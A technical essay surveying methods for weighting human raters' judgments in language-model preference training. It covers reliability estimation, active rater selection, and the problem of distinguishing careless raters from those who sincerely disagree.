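For a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, there is an exact formula for the best weights. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely in advance, that rater i is right with a known probability pᵢ whichever is true, and that raters err independently. Given everyone's answers, the odds in favor of "yes" are a product. Each rater who said "yes" contributes a factor pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and each rater who said "no" contributes (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

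log odds of "yes" = Σ wᵢ over the raters who said "yes" − Σ wᵢ over those who said "no", with wᵢ = log [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)].

The most probable answer is therefore the winner of a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy p has weight log(p / (1 − p)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman analyzed it in 1984, including cases where raters' errors are related. Step 3 of the simplified Dawid–Skene method computes the same weighted vote, using estimated accuracies instead of known ones.

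A rater with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater with accuracy 0.6 gets 0.41. Five of the less accurate raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the more accurate rater outvotes them even when they all agree. Six have a combined weight of 2.43 and can outvote the more accurate rater, but only if all six agree.

A simple majority of the one strong rater and the six weak ones is right 79% of the time, while a weighted vote is right 90.1% of the time. The strong rater alone is right 90% of the time, so the six weak raters add a tenth of a percentage point to the weighted vote.

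Weights are a poor guide to who decides the result. Each of the five weak raters has almost a tenth of the total weight, 48% between them, but none of them can ever change the outcome. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by listing every way the others could vote and counting the cases in which this voter's choice settles the result. With five weak raters, the strong rater settles the result in all 32 cases. With six weak raters, the strong rater does so in 62 of 64 cases and each weak rater in 2 of 64. When the indices in this second case are scaled to add up to 1, the strong rater has 84% of the power with 47% of the weight.

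How much this matters in training depends on whether the developer keeps the probability or only the winning answer. Suppose the strong rater says "yes", five weak raters say "no", and "yes" wins with a probability of 54%. If the developer keeps only the winning answer, the item enters training as a plain "yes" and the weak raters' dissent is lost. Keeping the probability preserves their dissent, which almost cancels the strong rater's vote.

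The assumption of independence is the easiest to violate. If the five weak raters share one misreading of the instructions and always answer alike, their combined vote should have the weight of a single rater, 0.41, but the formula gives it 2.03. Small errors in estimating p have a large effect when p is near 1, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the weight to 4.60. A rater whose few answers all match the consensus would have an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, unless the developer limits it.

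### Reliability estimates in language model training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put CrowdBT's formula inside DPO. Let p = σ(g) be the probability that the language model in training gives to the rater's choice, and η the rater's reliability. The probability that the recorded choice is correct is then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].

DPO normally trains the model toward full confidence in the recorded choice. RE-PO trains it toward confidence w instead, which changes the factor that scales a comparison's gradient from σ(−g) to w − p. The table gives this factor for two raters.

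| Gap g | Plain DPO | RE-PO, η = 0.9 | RE-PO, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Under RE-PO, a choice that strongly contradicts the model keeps about a quarter of its usual influence on training if it comes from the first rater and almost none if it comes from the second. Cao and colleagues say that a very small w turns training against the recorded choice. With these formulas, that happens only when η is below 0.5, because otherwise w is always larger than p.

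After each batch of comparisons, a rater's reliability score, η, moves toward the average w of their choices in that batch. Since w is higher when the model already agrees with the choice, η partly measures agreement with the model being trained. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

They tested the method on MultiPref, which has 227 human raters. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. Their main experiments used comparisons from UltraFeedback with no record of who made them, so they treated all of them as the work of one "virtual annotator". The largest gain, 7 percentage points, came from this setting, where the method could not tell raters apart. That gain must therefore come from discounting surprising comparisons,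 which may also explain part of the gain on MultiPref. The 7-point gain also depended on starting η at 0.9, which gave a win rate of 35.5%. The other starting values tried gave about 31%, and plain DPO gave 28.5%.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates raters' reliability before training. The method runs the full Dawid–Skene model with three possible answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie), keeps the most probable answer for each item and drops the ties. It then multiplies each item's loss by a weight that increases with agreement among its raters, with reliable raters counting more toward that agreement. On MultiPref, the length-corrected win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. It was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the agreement weights, so most of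 the benefit came from the estimates.

The reliability estimates also change which items are used in training. Averaging all raters equally makes 12% of MultiPref's items ties, while Dawid–Skene makes 29% of them ties. Training drops these ties, which are mainly items on which raters disagreed. Most raters had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang, Zong and colleagues found that most of those below 0.4 had judged too few items for a stable estimate. Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify annotators, so they treated the first-listed judgment on every item as the work of one person, the second-listed judgment as the work of another, and so on. The resulting scores range from 0.48 to 0.70 but do not necessarily describe any actual person.

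One can also estimate the reliability of each comparison, regardless of who made it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight of exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the recorded choice. If all of one rater's comparisons had to share a weight, the formula would be the same as CrowdBT's. Luo et al. randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, then compared models trained on the altered labels with a plain DPO model trained on the original ones. Plain DPO on the altered labels won 46%, 42% and 35% of the time, respectively, while their method won 53%, 54% and 55%.

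Finding the reversed labels was harder. The method lowered the weight of about 30% of the reversed comparisons and 11–13% of the others, and at most half of the comparisons it flagged were reversed. It also won 53% of the time when no labels had been altered, so part of its advantage does not come from correcting planted errors. Luo and colleagues prove that when each comparison has one judgment, and reversed and correct labels are equally likely in advance, even the best test misclassifies a label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|Δ|), where Δ is the true score gap. That probability is about 5% at a gap of 3 and 50% when the outputs are equally good.

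REALM, from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, applies to labels instead of comparisons. It resembles MACE, with the language model's prediction in place of the correct answer:

P(label) = a · P_model(label) + (1 − a) / K.

K is the number of possible labels. Training adjusts the model and each rater's a together. This works even when every item has just one label, so that there are no labels for majority voting or Dawid–Skene to combine. On real crowdworkers' judgments of whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack, REALM raised accuracy with one label per item from 84.7% to 92.4%. When several raters' labels were available, accuracy was 93.5% with REALM, 91.6% with Dawid–Skene followed by ordinary training, and 84.9% with majority voting.

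These raters were real, but Ghiasvand and colleagues picked the 150 who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least, to make the pool as varied as possible. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference. In further tests with simulated raters answering multiple-choice questions, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5 points on average.

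### Negative trust

REALM can at best ignore a rater who is usually wrong on two-option questions, because its a cannot fall below zero. In one simulated test with such questions, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. The two less accurate raters are as informative as the first if their answers are reversed, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random". The log-odds formula reverses their answers by giving an accuracy of 0.1 a weight of −2.20.

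Many comparison models can reverse a rater's judgments, through an η below 0.5 or a negative β. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses reversal to train simulated robots. It gives each expert a trust value that can be positive, near zero or negative. If an expert with negative trust prefers the first of two robot movements, the second movement's score rises.

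The data alone can't determine which raters are answering in reverse. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, since β · Δ equals (−β) · (−Δ), so two opposite accounts fit the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start training with all scores at zero and all experts equally trusted, so the larger group sets the direction. All their experts are simulated. With three reliable experts and one who answered in reverse, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, it failed in all 200, trusting the three and reversing the reliable expert's answers. When training started from large random scores instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, even when reliable experts were the majority.

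An expert who answered in reverse only half the time ended with trust near zero or slightly above it. Trust becomes strongly negative only when a rater reverses answers consistently, which is more typical of people with a settled opposing view than of careless raters. Negative trust is worse for these people than a weight of zero, because each judgment they give moves the model away from what they asked for.

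### One correct answer per item

All these models assume that each item has one correct answer or each output one true score. Jin and colleagues call a question objective if it has a single correct answer and purely subjective if every answer is correct. A partially subjective question has several acceptable answers and at least one wrong one. Many judgments about chatbot responses are probably partially subjective, because two careful people can disagree about how cautious a reply should be and still both reject one that is false.

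Researchers handle the assumption differently. Xie and colleagues limit their method to tasks with a true quantity behind the judgments, such as the physical workload of a delivery route. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they want to recover a reference answer and leave modeling differing views to others. Huang, Zong and colleagues train on open-ended preferences and assume a "latent true preference" for each comparison, though they say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer. Their formulas still contain a single true preference per comparison, and a rater's reliability score falls each time the rater departs from it. Carla would score 0.63 whether she was rushing through the questions or applying a stricter standard than Anna and Ben.

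## Why might a learner prefer to ask a less reliable rater?

A rater who is never asked has no influence on the trained model. When a developer collects comparisons one at a time, the rule for choosing the next rater therefore affects whose judgments count, even before any answers are weighted. Under the usual model of how people compare outputs, asking the most reliable rater available is often the wrong choice.

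### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, propose an algorithm that picks a rater for each question. They assume that all raters share one reward function and that the learner already knows each rater's sensitivity, β. The chance that a rater prefers output a to output b is again σ(β · Δ), where Δ is a's lead in score. The learner doesn't know the scores. It keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and repeats four steps:

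1. Draw two outputs at random.
2. For each rater, calculate what the belief would become after either answer.
3. Calculate the expected error of the new belief, averaging over both answers and over all the reward functions the current belief allows.
4. Ask the rater with the lowest expected error, and update the belief with the answer.

Barnett and colleagues measure error by squared distance from the true reward function or by how little probability the belief assigns to it. They avoid a measure common in earlier work, how much of the belief an answer rules out. A more sensitive rater's answers always rule out more, but the remaining belief is not necessarily more accurate.

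### What mistakes reveal

Suppose output *a* is slightly better than output *b*. A perfectly consistent rater chooses *a* every time, and would do the same if *a* were far better, so the rater's answers show which output is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes confuses outputs of similar value might choose *a* in 60% of comparisons, which shows that the gap is small. If the same rater chose *a* in 99% of comparisons, the gap would have to be large.

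Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number, shows when this matters. For one answer about the gap Δ, it is

information = β² · p(1 − p), with p = σ(β · Δ).

Raising β increases β², which reflects how steeply choices respond to the gap, but it reduces p(1 − p) because the answer becomes more predictable.

| True gap Δ | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
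| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the scores are equal, the more reliable rater (β = 2) gives four times as much information per answer as the less reliable one (β = 1). When the scores differ by 2, the less reliable rater gives more. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 240 answers from the β = 1 rater, compared with about 350 from the β = 2 rater. The information per answer is also the average square of an answer's pull on the estimated gap. Once the model has the gap right, the β = 2 rater picks the higher-scoring option 98% of the time, and those answers hardly change the estimate.

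For any nonzero gap, the most informative rater would choose the better output about 92% of the time. A less reliable rater can therefore be more informative only when the more reliable one would choose the better output more often than that. Someone who answers at random has β = 0 and gives no information at any gap.

If a developer only needs to know which output is better, the more consistent rater is preferable however much the outputs differ in value. The size of the difference matters when one good has to be traded against another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 points to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application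 and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The student prefers application papers to benchmark papers in both cases, so knowing the order of preference isn't enough to choose the better conference.

In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a noisy professor is more informative than an accurate one, but only just. The noisy professor, with β = 0.01, would choose application over benchmark papers 50.7% of the time, so estimating the 3-point gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers. The accurate professor, with β = 50, would practically never make a mistake. Someone in between would be far more useful than either.

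The idea has a precursor in *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan. They found in simulations that a learner could infer a person's goals better from some kinds of irrational behavior than from perfectly rational behavior, provided it had the correct model of the irrationality.

### Do people's mistakes follow the formula?

Barnett and colleagues simulated a learner estimating how much diners value a restaurant's cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. It could put 100 questions to 21 simulated raters, whose β values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4, with a higher β meaning a more consistent rater. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times with new true values. Active selection of raters gave lower error than always asking the most consistent rater, choosing raters at random or always asking one with β = 1. The preferred β also fell as learning went on. At first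 the learner had to find out which features were good or bad, and consistent raters were best for that. Later it had to learn how good or bad the features were, and less consistent raters were more useful.

There is less evidence from people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The formula predicts this pattern, but there were only 75 comparisons in all, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons because these were more consistent. Under Barnett and colleagues' model, the inconsistency of the other comparisons would itself be evidence that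 the responses in those pairs were close in quality.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues against inferring the strength of a preference from choices at all. Most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so a learner can't observe how often people choose one over the other. In the paper's experiments, the Bradley–Terry model also predicted people's direct ratings of strength poorly. The first objection is weaker when a reward model can pool similar comparisons, as it did in the restaurant simulation. The second is harder to answer, because a learner can infer the strength of a preference from mistakes only if people make them in the pattern the model assumes.

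A developer can also learn how much better one output is than another by asking a consistent rater directly or by timing the rater's answers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add most when preferences are strong, which is where a consistent rater's choices are least informative. The weak results from timing in *ResponseRank* are a reason for caution, but a developer who can measure preference strength separately has less need to infer it from a rater's mistakes.

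### Unknown sensitivities and unequal costs

In practice, the learner has to estimate each rater's sensitivity. Freedman and colleagues do this by asking every rater about the same pair of items, and they must already know which item is better. If P is the share of a rater's answers that favor the worse item, the estimate is log(1/P − 1). A rater who chooses the worse item 12% of the time has an estimated sensitivity of 2.0, and one who chooses it 2% of the time has 3.9.

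The second rater is therefore about twice as sensitive, but the actual sensitivities could be 1 and 2 with a score gap of 2, or 2 and 4 with a score gap of 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that scaling up all the scores and scaling down the sensitivities to match leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Raters can still be compared as long as their sensitivities are on the same scale. When Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated raters with β of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish those two raters, but not two with similar sensitivities.

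The researchers' algorithm also plans further ahead than the one by Barnett and colleagues. At each step, it either acts on what it has learned or pays for another answer. It learned the values more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. When the researchers raised the professors' fees, it queried them less often and took longer to find the best conference.

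Cost is a second reason to ask a less reliable rater. When scores are equal, one answer from the β = 2 rater gives as much information as four from the β = 1 rater. If the β = 2 rater charges more than four times as much per answer, the learner gets more information for the same money from the β = 1 rater.

### Tests on human judgments

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) reports the most direct test on recorded human judgments. Its method chooses the comparison and the rater together, using the Fisher information for all the reward model's parameters at once. It also lets a rater's sensitivity vary by topic, since a lawyer may judge legal answers consistently and music recommendations erratically.

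They applied it to PRISM, sorting the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and allowed 5,000 comparisons. They tested each resulting reward model by having it pick the best of several recorded answers, then looking up the scores people had given the answers it picked. The table shows the average scores, on PRISM's 100-point scale, for two batch sizes.

| What the method chooses | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
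|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Rater only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both beat random choice, but by at most about a point. Choosing only the rater did better than random choice with one batch size and worse with the other. On parts of RewardBench, choosing only the rater beat random choice in 8 of 18 comparisons, while choosing both beat it in 17.

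Liu and colleagues prove that the most sensitive rater is not always the most informative, but their experiment did not include a method that always asks the most sensitive group. Active selection also may not help when people provide the answers. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no method learned better from crowdsourced labels by choosing its questions than by drawing them at random. So far, the case for asking less consistent people rests on mathematics and simulations.

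### Informative does not mean competent

At a gap of 2, the raters with β = 1 and β = 2 choose the better output 88% and 98% of the time. The log-odds rule for combining votes would give them weights of 2 and 4, because the second is the better judge, but active selection would send the question to the first.

Competence, in this model, belongs to the rater, or to the rater on a given topic, while informativeness also depends on the outputs being compared and on what the learner already believes. The β = 1 rater can therefore become the preferred one halfway through a project without getting any better at the task. If that happens, the developer could not honestly tell the β = 2 rater that the questions went to other raters because they had better judgment.

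If everyone shares one reward function, this inequality does the raters little harm. Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's belief converges on the true reward function as long as the raters' sensitivities are positive and finite. The choice of rater then affects how quickly the belief converges, and someone who is never asked still ends up with a model that reflects their values.

### When raters want different things

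Barnett and colleagues leave the case of raters with different reward functions to future work, and Freedman and colleagues leave it to social choice theory. But people who compare chatbot answers often want different things, and when they do, the choice of whom to ask affects what the learner learns as well as how fast it learns.

Suppose half the raters have β = 1 and think a is better than b by 2 points, while the other half have β = 2 and think b is better by 2 points. The learner assumes there is a single gap between a and b and fits it to all the answers. If it asks both halves equally often, it estimates that b is better by 0.5 points, because β already acts as a weight in the formula.

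Now suppose the learner always asks the rater with the higher Fisher information at its current estimate. The scores start equal, so it asks the β = 2 half, whose answers move b into the lead. Once b leads by more than 1.66, the β = 1 raters become more informative. The learner asks one of them, the answer usually favors a, and the lead shrinks until the β = 2 half is more informative again. The estimate settles with b ahead by 1.66. The β = 1 raters get about 4% of the questions, even though they make up half the pool, they answered carefully, and the algorithm followed its rule correctly.

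"β = 2" may not mean that the second half are more careful, because someone who cares twice as much about the difference makes the same choices as someone who is twice as consistent. Freedman and colleagues also worry that estimated sensitivities could track seniority, education or cultural background, so that the system asks some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and putting fairness constraints on who gets asked.

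A learner can also choose raters to capture disagreement. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested several rules for doing this on recorded labels. One picks the annotator who has most often used the label that is rarest so far. Another picks the annotator least similar to the others available. The second rule was tested on a dataset in which 172 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. For the tenth of annotators whose answers the model predicted worst, it reduced the distance between predictions and answers from 0.453 with random annotators to 0.370, where zero is a perfect match. But the fit to the overall spread of answers got worse, from 0.100 to 0.142. On a hate speech dataset with about three annotations per item, the rules made little difference because there were so few annotators to choose from for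 each item.

Even a representative set of answers has to be combined. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) models people's preferences individually and combines them with a social choice function, an explicit rule for turning individual rankings into a winner. Each person's influence then depends on a rule someone chose for that purpose rather than on how useful their next answer would be to the learner.

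## Can a reliability score tell error from sincere disagreement?

Carla often disagreed with Anna and Ben, and her low reliability score could reflect either carelessness or a stricter standard. The difference lies in her reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error when the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, and treats other disagreement as genuine variation. Reliability scores can't make this distinction because they use only the labels, which don't record reasons. A low score gives one rater less influence, and a whole group that departs from the rest for the same reason can lose almost all of its influence.

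### How careful raters come to look careless

Suppose 80% of a project's raters belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Raters in both groups give the answer they believe 95% of the time and the other answer by mistake 5% of the time. The groups hold the same belief about 60% of the items and opposite beliefs about the other 40%, the contested items.

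The developer scores everyone against the majority group's answers. Majority raters match these answers 95% of the time. Minority raters do so too on uncontested items, but on contested ones they match only when they slip:

accuracy of a minority rater = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

The log-odds rule gives each majority rater, with an accuracy of 0.95, a weight of 2.94 and each minority rater, with an accuracy of 0.59, a weight of 0.36. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 3%, and one majority rater can outvote eight minority raters who all agree. The penalty grows with the contested share c, because a minority rater's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.9c. Minority raters would have zero weight if half the items were contested, and negative weight if more than half were.

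The majority's answers can become the standard without anyone choosing them. If 80% of raters give the majority's answer to a contested item 95% of the time, and the other 20% give it 5% of the time, a randomly chosen rater gives it 77% of the time. A majority vote among five such raters produces it 92% of the time. Methods such as Dawid–Skene and MACE, which infer the answers from agreement among raters, tend toward the same standard.

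Carelessness can also produce a score of 0.59. The table includes two more raters, both careless. One reads a random fifth of the items as carefully as the others do and flips a coin for the rest. The other always clicks "safe", which is the majority's answer to 70% of the items, contested or not.

| Rater | Matches majority's answers | Log-odds weight | Same answer when asked twice | Matches on uncontested items |
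|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority group | 95% | 2.94 | 91% | 95% |
| Careful, minority group | 59% | 0.36 | 91% | 95% |
| Reads a fifth, guesses the rest | 59% | 0.36 | 52% | 59% |
| Always clicks "safe" | 70% | 0.85 | 100% | 70% |

The score can't distinguish the careful minority rater from the guesser, and it gives a rater who reads nothing more than twice the weight of either. The last two columns show what a developer could learn by repeating items or by scoring raters only on items that both groups answer alike.

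Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of both. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes.

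That conclusion is plausible, but reading a pair of responses only shows why careful people might disagree about it, which may not be why these annotators did. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, the disagreement could still end up in the "length" category. Differences in taste also don't necessarily follow group lines, so 39% is not an estimate of c.

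### Filtering out spammers

Developers often use reliability scores to remove spammers, annotators who click through a task for the money. To test this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) needed datasets that still included known spammers' answers. Of the 22 they considered, only two qualified. In one, 123 people, 19 of whom the dataset's creators had identified as spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work.

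Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three scores and removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked. The scores were MACE's estimate of competence, average agreement with other annotators (measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), and CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.

On the survey, none of the scores classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator takes one away, so at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were genuine. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%. Once they removed more than about 5% of annotators, all three methods moved the average labels further from those of the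 genuine annotators. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two pools, so a developer who tried to remove that many people would go well past 5%.

The scores fail partly because they are designed to detect random answering. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine annotators, and those who stood out were less random than other people, giving much the same answer every time. When Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones who answered at random, all three scores worked well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE caught all of them in the harmful-language data but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so always choosing it looked like competence. The "safe" clicker in the table benefits in the same way.

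Even the "known" spammers may be mislabeled, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge. The spammer labels came from manual checks that combined attention tests, metadata and labeling behavior. To the extent that those checks relied on unusual answers, they could have flagged people who sincerely disagreed.

### A separate answer for each group

A model could avoid holding everyone to one group's answers by giving each group its own standard. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE to do this. It still estimates each rater's competence, but it infers a separate answer for each group on every item and assumes that an attentive rater gives their own group's answer. If it inferred the group answers correctly in the 80/20 example, both groups would score 95%.

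Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data much like that example, with 150 raters split 80/20, 500 items with two possible answers, and five labels per item. They varied the share of contested items from none to all, and the average rate of random answers from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Five other methods, including majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE, recovered the majority's answers but did worse on the minority's as more items became contested. The correlation between estimated and true competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE.

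These correlations did not differ significantly between majority and minority raters. MACE could still score one group too low, because lowering every member's score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation within that group.

Small groups are the main difficulty. With five randomly assigned labels per item, about a third of the items have no label from a group that makes up 20% of raters, since 0.8⁵ = 0.33. For those items, the model has to estimate the group's answer from other items. In a second simulation, where a fifth of the items were contested, five labels per item recovered the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy took more than 15 labels per item. Ivey and colleagues advise developers to make sure each group labels enough items, which is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

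The simulated raters behave exactly as the model assumes, so the tests on real data matter more. Ivey and colleagues took politeness and offensiveness ratings from people who had given their demographic details, and trained classifiers to predict the distribution of each group's answers. Training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions for politeness than training on majority-vote labels, MACE's labels or the raw ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Reading through the offensiveness data, the researchers found that people disagreed over, for example, whether an encouraging remark containing a swear word was offensive. They concluded that the disagreement did not systematically follow the demographic groups they had used.

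NUTMEG therefore helps only if the developer has chosen groups that match the disagreement. Within each group, the model still assumes one correct answer. If a fifth of a group's members reject its usual answer on 40% of items, those members score 59% by the earlier arithmetic, however careful they are. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against inferring individuals' views from their group's average. They cite work in which demographic attributes did not consistently explain how people labeled word similarity or sentiment.

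### Grouping raters by their behavior

A developer who has no demographic data, or doubts that it is relevant, can look for groups in the labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran credit Kairam and Heer with clustering crowdworkers by their annotation behavior in 2016. The 2021 model avoids groups by giving every annotator, including any spammer, a separate output. Across seven tasks, it predicted majority labels as well as or better than a model trained on the majority vote.

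In the 80/20 example, two careful minority raters agree on 91% of items, while a minority rater and a majority rater agree on 58%. Clustering would easily find the two groups if the raters had enough items in common, but often they don't. In NUTMEG's simulation, each rater labels about 17 of the 500 items, so two raters share about half an item on average.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) cluster annotators using only anonymous IDs, by computing the agreement between each pair and applying a standard clustering algorithm. They tested this on 40 datasets covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, but 25 of the datasets had only as many annotators as labels per item, so each annotator counted as a separate cluster.

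Belay and colleagues sorted 11 annotators who labeled sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin into three clusters. The best clustered model scored 71.8 on a measure of accuracy that counts every label category equally, compared with 23.5 for a model trained on majority votes. But they scored the models against majority-vote labels, so a higher score means that a model predicts the majority better and doesn't show whether minority views survived.

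An annotator's influence also depends on parts of the method that have little to do with viewpoints. The number of clusters is set by the smallest number of labels any item has, usually three, regardless of how many views the annotators hold. Each cluster then gets one vote in the final label. In the Pidgin data, two clusters have three members and the other has five, so each annotator in a smaller cluster has a larger share of a vote.

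Clustering assumes that people who agree share a perspective, but people can also agree because they are careless in the same way. Two people who always click "safe" agree on every item and would form the tightest cluster in the data. The spammers who stood out in the tests by Fleisig and colleagues were mostly of this kind, so a developer would have to remove them before clustering.

### Asking the same rater twice

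Repeating some items gives a different kind of evidence. Suppose a contested item from the 80/20 example has many anonymous labels, 77% of them for the majority's answer. On another item, nobody has a firm view, and each rater would choose the most common answer 77% of the time. The two sets of labels look the same, even though raters disagree about the first item and are all unsure about the second.

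Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell such cases apart. If the same raters answer an item twice, however, a simple relationship holds:

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of a rater with themselves = τ / 2.

Here τ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance of the raters' average answers, with the two possible answers coded as +1 and −1. On the contested item, two randomly chosen raters disagree 35% of the time, while a rater asked twice gives different answers 9.5% of the time. τ is twice this gap of 26 percentage points, or 0.52. On the item where everyone wavers, both rates are 35%, so τ is zero.

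Raters may also split because they consider two outputs equally good and the form makes them pick one. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain reveals this, which repeated labels alone don't, and that using both identifies all three sources of disagreement. Their simulation used 512 ordinary labels per item in addition to the repeated ones. Real projects typically collect three to five, so a developer could at best estimate persistent disagreement as an average over many items.

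The formula also assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Raters who remember their first answer will seem firmer in their views than they are. Repeating questions exposes the guesser in the table, but the careless rater who always clicks "safe" gives the same answer every time and so looks like someone with strong convictions. Saravanan and colleagues add that persistent disagreement can come from different readings of the task rather than different values.

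Asking raters to review their own answers reveals more about their reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset of 500 sentence pairs in which four annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators explained each label in writing. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. An error can therefore be defined either as a label that departs from the consensus or as one that the annotator who gave it rejects on review.

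The definitions give opposite results for ambiguous items. Ambiguity multiplied the odds that annotators would depart from the consensus by nine, but it reduced the odds that they would reject their own label by about a third. The first figure partly results from the method, since Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. Still, a reliability score based on consensus would have penalized people mostly for labels they stood by two months later. However, four annotators who write explanations are not typical of a crowdsourced project, and people can stand by a label even when they have misread the item.

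### What labels alone cannot settle

Strong assumptions can sometimes make up for missing rater identities. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) considers pooled comparisons from two hidden types of rater, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. The pooled data do not always determine both sets of scores. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), they do if there are at least five items and the data cover every pair of them, apart from exceptional combinations of scores. Most preference datasets contain only one or a few comparisons per prompt, so they fall far short of this condition. Even recovering both sets of scores would not show whether one type of rater is mistaken.

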